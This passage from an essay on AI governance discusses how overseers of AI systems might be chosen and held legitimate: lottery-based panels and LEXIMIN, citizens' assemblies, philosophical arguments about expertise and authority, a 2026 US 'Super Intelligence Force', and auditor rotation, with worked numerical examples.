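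| Volunteers | Number | Chance if every valid pair is equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 6 | 15% | 12.5% |
| Older non-graduates | 3 | 30% | 25% |
| Older graduates | 2 | 5% | 12.5% |
| Young non-graduates | 1 | 10% | 25% |

LEXIMIN pairs a young graduate with an older non-graduate 75% of the time instead of 90%. Each older graduate's chance of selection rises from 5% to 12.5%, which is the lowest chance anyone has. LEXIMIN can't make everyone's chance equal because the quotas reserve as many places for the four non-graduates as for the eight graduates.

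In the ten real panels that Flanigan and colleagues examined, the selection algorithm LEXIMIN gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen between 26% and 65% of the chance that every volunteer would have had without quotas. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits such panels, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

The other column follows the proposal in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) to make the draw as random as the quotas allow, which in the example means giving every valid pair the same chance. The advantage is that organisers have to justify only their quotas, whereas LEXIMIN also requires them to choose a definition of fairness. The disadvantage in the example is that each older graduate has only a one in 20 chance of being selected.

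Volunteers can check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped turn LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines then picked the panel by drawing three digits in a live broadcast, and every volunteer could look up how many of the panels included her. Such a draw is much easier to verify than a company's statement that it chose a trustee for her strong character.

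It is harder to check what volunteers report about themselves. No certificate proves, for example, that someone didn't go to university. In the earlier example, a graduate who pretends not to have a degree raises her chance of selection from 2.9% to about 10%. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), LEXIMIN is especially vulnerable to such lies because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest ones. An alternative that limits the highest chances often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

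### What the draw cannot correct

Typically only 2% to 5% of the people invited to an assembly agree to take part. Quotas can correct for differences between people who accept and people who refuse only if the organisers have measured those differences. Organisers usually know how many graduates live in a country, but not how many people are excited enough about AI to spend several weekends at an assembly on it.

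Suppose 30% of the population are enthusiastic about AI, and 10% of them accept the invitation, compared with only 2% of everyone else. Overall, 4.4% of those invited would accept, and about 68% of the volunteers would be enthusiasts. A panel of 50 would then have around 34 enthusiasts instead of 15. It could match the country in age, gender and education and still be lenient toward AI companies. LEXIMIN wouldn't help, since it makes the chances of selection more equal among people who have already volunteered.

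The organisers could ask volunteers about their attitude to AI and add a quota for it. They would need to know how common each attitude is among the public, though, and a survey to find out would probably miss some of the same people who ignored the invitation. A higher response rate would reduce the problem, so it might be worth paying members well and providing childcare.

Random selection makes an oversight panel harder for a company to influence, even if the panel doesn't perfectly represent the public. The company can't lobby panel members before the draw, because nobody knows who they will be. Once the panel dissolves, its members have no seat or client to keep. The company could still try to influence them while they sit, so a panel that takes months to decide loses some of this protection.

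### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Recent assemblies on AI have been small. In the spring of 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County, Washington State, spent three weekends working out how the county administration should use AI. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026) reports that the county selected them at random, taking account of age, gender, background and place of residence. They worked together for about 40 hours. At an illustrative $20 an hour, their time would have been worth about $23,000, before the cost of organisers, experts and rooms.

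EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland for a citizens' assembly on AI. The Swiss statistical office had supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, according to the EPFL AI Center. The center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that the assembly made 20 proposals on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

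The Snohomish assembly advised a county about its own use of AI, so its sponsor could adopt the recommendations directly. EPFL can't make law, so its assembly's proposals depend on persuading politicians who didn't ask for them. The sponsor matters for assemblies on other subjects too. Ireland's parliament commissioned two assemblies that, according to Flanigan and colleagues, led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. A sponsor could promise to explain, within a year, which recommendations it rejected and why.

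Most of these exercises, including Collective Constitutional AI, set rules for AI systems or for organisations that use them, and did not choose overseers. A demand for meaningful human control implies that somebody must be in control, but leaves open who that should be and how to judge whether that person is capable of exercising it.

The next step may be a permanent assembly. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends that the British government establish one on AI and society to discuss problems and propose policies. A precedent in health is the Citizens Council of NICE, the body that advises on treatments in England, which has provided regular input, according to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*. Xiyue (2026) points out in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that supporting assemblies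 in general doesn't settle which decisions about AI they should make.

### Letting citizens confirm overseers

None of these assemblies voted on a candidate for an oversight job, and the public has no vote on nominees to Meta's Oversight Board either.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate came somewhat closer by letting citizens help oversee its own work. According to *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, its governance committee set the agenda and supervised the process. The prime minister nominated two co-chairs, who appointed 13 people from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Citizens from the convention took turns in two further seats, about one in nine of the total.

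Public confirmation has a closer parallel in American courts. In some states, an official appoints judges, and voters later decide whether each one stays. Many voters know little about the judges on the ballot, and they would probably know even less about AI auditors. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 83% of respondents didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their country.

A panel drawn by lot would have time to learn. For example, Anthropic's trustees could continue to choose their successors, but a panel of 49 residents could question each nominee and reject her by majority vote. The panel would see her financial interests, her past decisions and the results of any test she had taken. The trustees would still find the candidates, since that would be hard for people without contacts in the field. If the panel rejected someone, the trustees would have to propose another person,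 so they could no longer fill vacancies with like-minded friends without the panel's approval.

How well such a panel would choose depends on how well its members judge people. If each member independently has a 60% chance of making the right decision about a nominee, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if the nominee is a skilled deceiver and each member has only a 45% chance of recognizing it, the majority will recognize it only about 24% of the time, which is worse than a single member would do. The members also hear the same presentations, so their mistakes won't be independent, and a company that wrote the briefing could mislead them all.

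Researchers could test how well panels spot dishonest auditors before anyone gives the panels a veto. Several panels could review the files of auditors like those in the Gujarat trial, without seeing the independent measurements that exposed false reports, and vote on which auditors to keep. If the panels rejected the dishonest auditors more reliably than experienced officials did, that would be a good reason to let panels confirm AI auditors.

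## Whether anyone can legitimately decide who is trustworthy

If panels drawn by lot rejected dishonest auditors more reliably than officials do, that would show that they are good at it. It wouldn't show that they have the right to decide who oversees AI systems. Companies and ministries that choose overseers need such a right too, and a natural way to claim it is to argue from skill to power:

1. Some people oversee AI systems better than others.
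2. A procedure can identify them.
3. People who oversee better should hold the power to do it.
4. So the people whom the procedure picks should hold that power.

Philosophers call the political version of this argument epistocracy, or rule by those who know. Most overseers have far less power than a ruler, which makes the argument easier to accept, though more so when it is applied to a radiologist than to someone who can stop the release of a model.

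### Do some people oversee AI better than others?

Some overseers are clearly better than others at tasks with a right answer. One radiologist, for example, may find more planted errors in a set of scans than her colleague without overturning more correct results. But when the task is to judge fairness, an overseer's score depends on which definition of fairness the test uses, so calling one overseer better than another means little until someone has chosen a definition.

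The best overseer may also be a group. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a paper on whether a superintelligent AI could govern legitimately, summarises Hélène Landemore's argument that people who think differently and deliberate together outperform individual experts, however capable. Suppose Anna finds 80 of 100 planted errors, Ben finds 75 and Carla finds 50, but Ben catches only two errors that Anna misses, while Carla catches 15. If all three rarely overturn correct results, a hospital that hired the two highest scorers, Anna and Ben, would get a team that finds 82 errors, while Anna and Carla would find 95.

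### Can a procedure find them?

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by "guardians" who know better than everyone else. In Rost's summary, he thought it practically impossible for anyone to have the knowledge and virtue this would take, and saw no identifiable group that had shown the necessary competence. An overseer needs much less knowledge than a ruler, and a test with planted errors can measure a good part of it. Virtue is harder to measure. Employers and governments mostly look for it in references, interviews and clean records, and a careful cheat can do well on all three.

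Education can serve as a shortcut for choosing overseers. Germany, for example, requires supervisors of driverless cars to have an engineering qualification. The philosopher David Estlund worries that selecting people by education introduces hidden biases, since educated people differ from others in more than what they know. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to flag fraudulent claims and needs people to catch the wrongful flags. Graduates catch 75% of those against people with regular jobs, but only 40% of those against people who live on casual work. Overseers without a degree catch 60% of both. If a fifth of the wrongful flags concern casual workers, graduates catch 68% overall and look like the better choice. But casual workers are worse off with them, and the office won't notice this if its test for overseers includes no such cases.

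The office could add these cases once someone suspected a problem, and people without degrees presumably have biases of their own. But the office can only test for biases that somebody has thought of.

### Does skill give anyone the right to decide?

According to Rost, Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that superior knowledge automatically confers authority. A woman may know far more about nutrition than her neighbours, but that doesn't entitle her to inspect their fridges. Another philosopher, Daniel Viehoff, also rejects this assumption, and his argument doesn't depend on doubts about expertise.

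Estlund also requires that a justification for power be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Roughly, a selector may ignore an objection to an auditor's race, but not a reasonable objection, even if it is mistaken. The casual workers' objection therefore counts if they could reasonably suspect that graduates are biased against them, even if they can't prove it.

This requirement is very demanding, because someone could reasonably object to almost any way of choosing overseers, including a lottery. Somebody also has to decide which objections are reasonable. If the requirement ruled out every procedure, AI systems would run without overseers, and people harmed by the systems' errors could reasonably object to that too. It seems more sensible to use the requirement to compare procedures than to insist that one satisfy it completely.

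### The best defence of choosing experts

The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further than most defenders of expertise. According to Rost's summary, he argues that voters have proved incompetent and that this justifies restricting who takes part in politics. Many people would find that insulting. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise, and it is hard to see how taking away someone's vote could do that.

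Vetting overseers is easier to justify by starting from the people at risk than from the expert's merits. A defendant has a serious complaint if the jurors who convicted him slept through the evidence, even if the court picked them fairly. A patient has a similar complaint if the person who checks the AI's reading of her scan can't read scans. And few people feel insulted when a hospital won't let them check other people's scans.

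This is a good argument for a pass mark, but it doesn't show that the highest scorer should get the job. If twelve candidates can all do it well enough, a regulator could draw lots among them, or let an elected council choose, without wronging any patient.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority helps explain when people should follow an expert whose reasoning they don't understand. In Rost's account, Raz considers an authority legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this from the authority's track record, but only if they can evaluate its performance independently. They can't do that for an overseer whose results are secret, even if she is good at her job. Rost similarly argues that delegating power to central banks and regulatory agencies works because legislatures or voters can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power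 back.

The third step of the argument therefore needs a condition. People who are better at oversight may hold the power if those subject to it, or their representatives, can check the results and take that power away.

### Who vets the vetters?

If a ministry vets auditors, someone should presumably vet the ministry's officials, someone else should vet that person, and so on without end.

The chain of vetting can stop at something anyone can check. Volunteers for the citizens' assembly in Michigan could look themselves up in the list of possible panels and watch the draw, so they didn't have to trust the organisers' character.

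Overseers can also check each other instead of forming a chain. Laux suggests setting up several institutions with enough similar technical competence to control each other. As with the root zone's keyholders, this works less well if they have too much in common, such as when they all recruit from the same company. Neither answer helps much with a fault that does harm once in 30 years, since even a bad overseer could have a clean record until then.

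### Criteria written by people already in power

OpenAI chose its raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers, and engineers from AI companies will help write California's criteria for verification organisations. People in such positions can write requirements that favour people like themselves, often without meaning to. For example, an engineer may sincerely believe that only someone who has worked at a leading AI company for five years can audit one.

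Insiders often know best what the work involves, and someone has to write the first version of the requirements, so it would be foolish to exclude them. But they could be made to justify the requirements they set. For example, if auditors from universities find as many planted faults as auditors with five years in the industry, the regulator should drop the experience requirement. An outside body could run the comparison, and each requirement could expire unless the results show that it predicts good work.

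No such test can confirm a requirement about values, but a representative group of people could at least vote on a draft of it, as about a thousand Americans did on principles for Anthropic's chatbot.

### Learning to pass the test

Published criteria let outsiders check a selection, but candidates can also use them to learn what to fake. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates for an auditing job have the necessary skill, and 90% of them pass the entrance test, along with 10% of the others. Of the 34 who pass, 27 are skilled, or 79%. Then a coaching firm obtains past questions, and its training raises the pass rate among unskilled candidates to 50%. Now 62 candidates pass, and only 44% of them are skilled.

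A regulator can avoid much of this by publishing the criterion but not the test. A candidate who knows that she must find 90 of 100 planted errors still doesn't know where they are. If the regulator plants new errors for each test, the easiest way to prepare may be to become good at finding them.

Assessments of integrity are hard to protect from coaching. A candidate who hears that the selectors value honesty can rehearse a story about a mistake she once admitted. Selectors should probably give more weight to facts that are hard to fake, such as having lost a job for reporting an employer's wrongdoing. But they can't make this a requirement, because most honest people have never been in that situation.

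### People outside the selecting community

Californians can elect a governor who changes the rules for AI auditors, but a woman in Kenya has no vote in that election, although she may get answers to her medical questions from the same chatbot Californians use. She also has no say in who serves on Anthropic's Trust or who rates answers for OpenAI.

Giving everyone affected a vote isn't practical, because nobody knows exactly whom a system will affect until people use it, and whom it affects depends partly on what the overseers allow. But outsiders could still have the right to complain, to hear reasons and to appeal. Meta's Oversight Board has ruled on posts about the Colombian police and a Scottish politician, though nobody in either country elected its members.

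Philip Pettit's theory of freedom suggests that this is only a partial solution. As Rost explains, Pettit thinks people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. A right of appeal reduces that power, but a foreign company that grants the right can usually take it away.

Institutions closer to the people affected could also select some of the overseers. The principle of subsidiarity, which Rost takes from Andreas Follesdal, assigns authority to the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. Kenya's health ministry could choose the people who check a chatbot's medical advice in Swahili. It makes less sense for every country to choose its own testers for weapons risks, because a model that helps someone build a weapon in one country endangers people in others.

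### Panels drawn by lot and blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that panels drawn by lot require everyone else to defer blindly. Suppose 49 residents spend a weekend questioning a nominee for Anthropic's Trust and reject her by 30 votes to 19. The panel may have resembled the public at first, but by the end its members know things that the public doesn't. The other residents didn't choose the panel and haven't heard the evidence, so it isn't obvious why they should accept its verdict rather than an expert's. Jürgen Habermas, in Rost's summary, wants legitimate law to come from communication among free and equal citizens, but only the 49 took part in such a discussion.

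Defenders of lotteries can answer that the main purpose of the draw is to prevent corruption. Nobody can buy a seat, campaign for one or give one to a friend. A resident can check that the draw was fair even if she knows nothing about the nominee. She only has to believe that nobody picked the 49 for their opinions, not that they are wise or speak for her.

That seems sufficient for a veto. If the panel wrongly rejects a nominee, the trustees lose a good candidate but can propose another within a few weeks. It is less convincing if the panel writes the rules for all AI auditors, because people who are hard to bribe can still write bad rules. In either case, it would help to publish the evidence and the reasons given by both the 30 and the 19. Most residents won't read them, but journalists and the rejected nominee probably will.

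### A competent overseer whom the public rejects

Suppose an auditor finds 95 of 100 planted faults and has no known conflicts of interest, but 70% of the public doesn't want her. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that more trust isn't a sensible aim in itself, and that people should trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't. On this view, the regulator should find out why people reject the auditor before campaigning to make her popular. They may remember that she once covered up a fault, which the vetting missed, or they may just dislike her accent, which is no evidence against her.

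The right response to a skilled but unpopular overseer also depends on her power. If she oversees head scans, the hospital should probably keep her and publish her results, so that patients have a reason to change their minds. Public rejection matters more if she is a trustee who can replace a company's directors, because her decisions involve value judgements, and her skill gives her no special claim to make those. She could advise the trustees instead, which would keep her knowledge available as long as they listened to her.

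### A popular overseer who fails the test

Suppose a well-known doctor wins 80% of a public vote to oversee a hospital's AI system, then takes a competence test. She catches 40% of the system's errors but overturns 5% of its correct results. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, she would miss 30 and introduce about 48, so the total would rise from 50 to 78.

She shouldn't get the job. Her popularity doesn't make her right more often, and patients haven't accepted the extra errors just because most of their neighbours like her. The hospital should review its test, though, since some voters have been her patients and may know of a skill it doesn't measure.

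Someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed haemorrhage. That is partly a question of values, so the public could reasonably elect the doctor to decide it. The hospital would then hire a separate, competent overseer to apply her answer.

### President Trump's choice of Jay Clayton

Politicians and the officials they appoint usually get their power without taking a competence test. On 4 October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Clayton is a long-time Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and has no background in the tech industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). However, Financial Express' *Who is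 Jay Clayton?* reports that he helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice.

Voters elected Trump, who chose Clayton. This gives Clayton an authority that no exam could, and voters know whom to blame if he does badly. But nobody appears to have published criteria for the post. The Senate confirmed Clayton as intelligence chief in July, before Trump announced his plan for an AI force in September, so the senators were judging him for a different job.

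Outsiders know only part of what Clayton can do. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the White House hasn't released detailed information about the force. From press reports and official statements, its work looks roughly like this:

- The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. By about 12 February 2027 it must report to Trump on AI's risks and on standards for advanced models, among other things.
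- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on carrying out the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September.
- Emil Michael, a defence official and one of three vice chairs, is developing ways for AI companies to warn the government about hacks and other incidents. The reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings.
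- The Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, as Clayton said in an interview covered by CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

None of these accounts mentions a power to stop a model's release. Attendees at the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

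Clayton may have more influence than this suggests. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is another of his vice chairs. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate AI cases and keep in contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. If a company went unpunished for hiding an incident, it could be hard to tell which of these officials had decided not to act.

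Clayton also affects the choice of other overseers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a 3 December meeting with the administration to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The milestones it lists include no qualifications for the auditor. Scott Kupor, the third vice chair, told CNBC that the government wouldn't simply wait for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. Without published qualifications, though, officials have no agreed standard for objecting to a company's choice of auditor.

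Clayton's lack of technical experience matters less than it would for someone who tests models. He has run a large regulator and can ask experts for advice, though he needs to know enough to notice when they are wrong. His instructions are a bigger concern. Trump told the force both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, and these aims can conflict. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and has rejected a pause in development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). An elected president is entitled to set such priorities, but people who worry most about AI's dangers can reasonably doubt that Clayton would recommend delaying an American model.

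Trump can remove Clayton, but voters can only change which members of Congress question him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations, including into AI companies. When the new Congress meets in January, the force will have about six weeks left.

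Representative Lori Trahan objected that the force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and so has her own plan to promote, but her objection has merit. A law could publish the criteria for Clayton's post, his powers and the grounds for removing him, and would still apply under the next president. The accord only suggests it may make sense "over time" to turn the companies' commitments into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

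### Laux's six principles

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad motives, and asks how institutions can limit the damage. He builds on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its rules assume that officials may abuse their power. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for AI oversight. He wrote the six mainly for public institutions but thinks companies may find them useful too.

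| Principle | What it asks for | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that the oversight works | A welfare office tests its overseers on wrongful fraud flags |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of auditors | A company changes its auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together | Three officials must confirm a face-recognition match |
| Limited competence of institutions | No single body with all the power | One agency tests models and another hears complaints |
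| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, and possibly liability for bad overseers | A rejected job applicant challenges the decision |
| Transparency | Public information that laypeople can understand | A hospital publishes its overseers' error rates |

Under these principles, nobody has to decide once and for all who is trustworthy. A ministry can give someone a limited task for a limited time, publish the results and take the task away if she does it badly. This is far easier to justify to people who doubt her than a certificate of good character would be.

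Laux expects all the applicable principles to help against bad incentives, but he is less sure about their effect on competence. For example, he thinks two people are almost always too few to gain much from combining their judgements, so the AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification should require a third if it is meant to improve accuracy. If three officials are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But groups can reinforce their members' errors, and adding officials can't settle what counts as a fair outcome.

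Laux admits that rotation reduces expertise, so he suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. He doesn't say how often auditors should rotate.

Invented figures show what the answer depends on. Suppose an auditor finds 80% of a client's faults each year from her second year onwards. She reports everything she finds in the first two years, but as she grows closer to the client, she reports only 90% of what she finds in the third year, 80% in the fourth and 70% in the fifth. The table gives the average share of the client's faults that she reports each year, depending on how many she finds in her first year.

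| Auditor changes after | If she finds 60% in her first year | If she finds 30% in her first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 30% |
| 2 years | 70% | 55% |
| 3 years | 71% | 61% |
| 4 years | 69% | 62% |
| 5 years | 66% | 60% |

Changing auditors every year is the worst policy in both columns, and by far the worst if the work is hard to learn. Terms of two to four years work about equally well for fast learners, while slow learners need at least three years. The regulator could make each change less disruptive by having the new auditor work alongside the old one for a few months, though the new auditor might also adopt the old one's loyalties.
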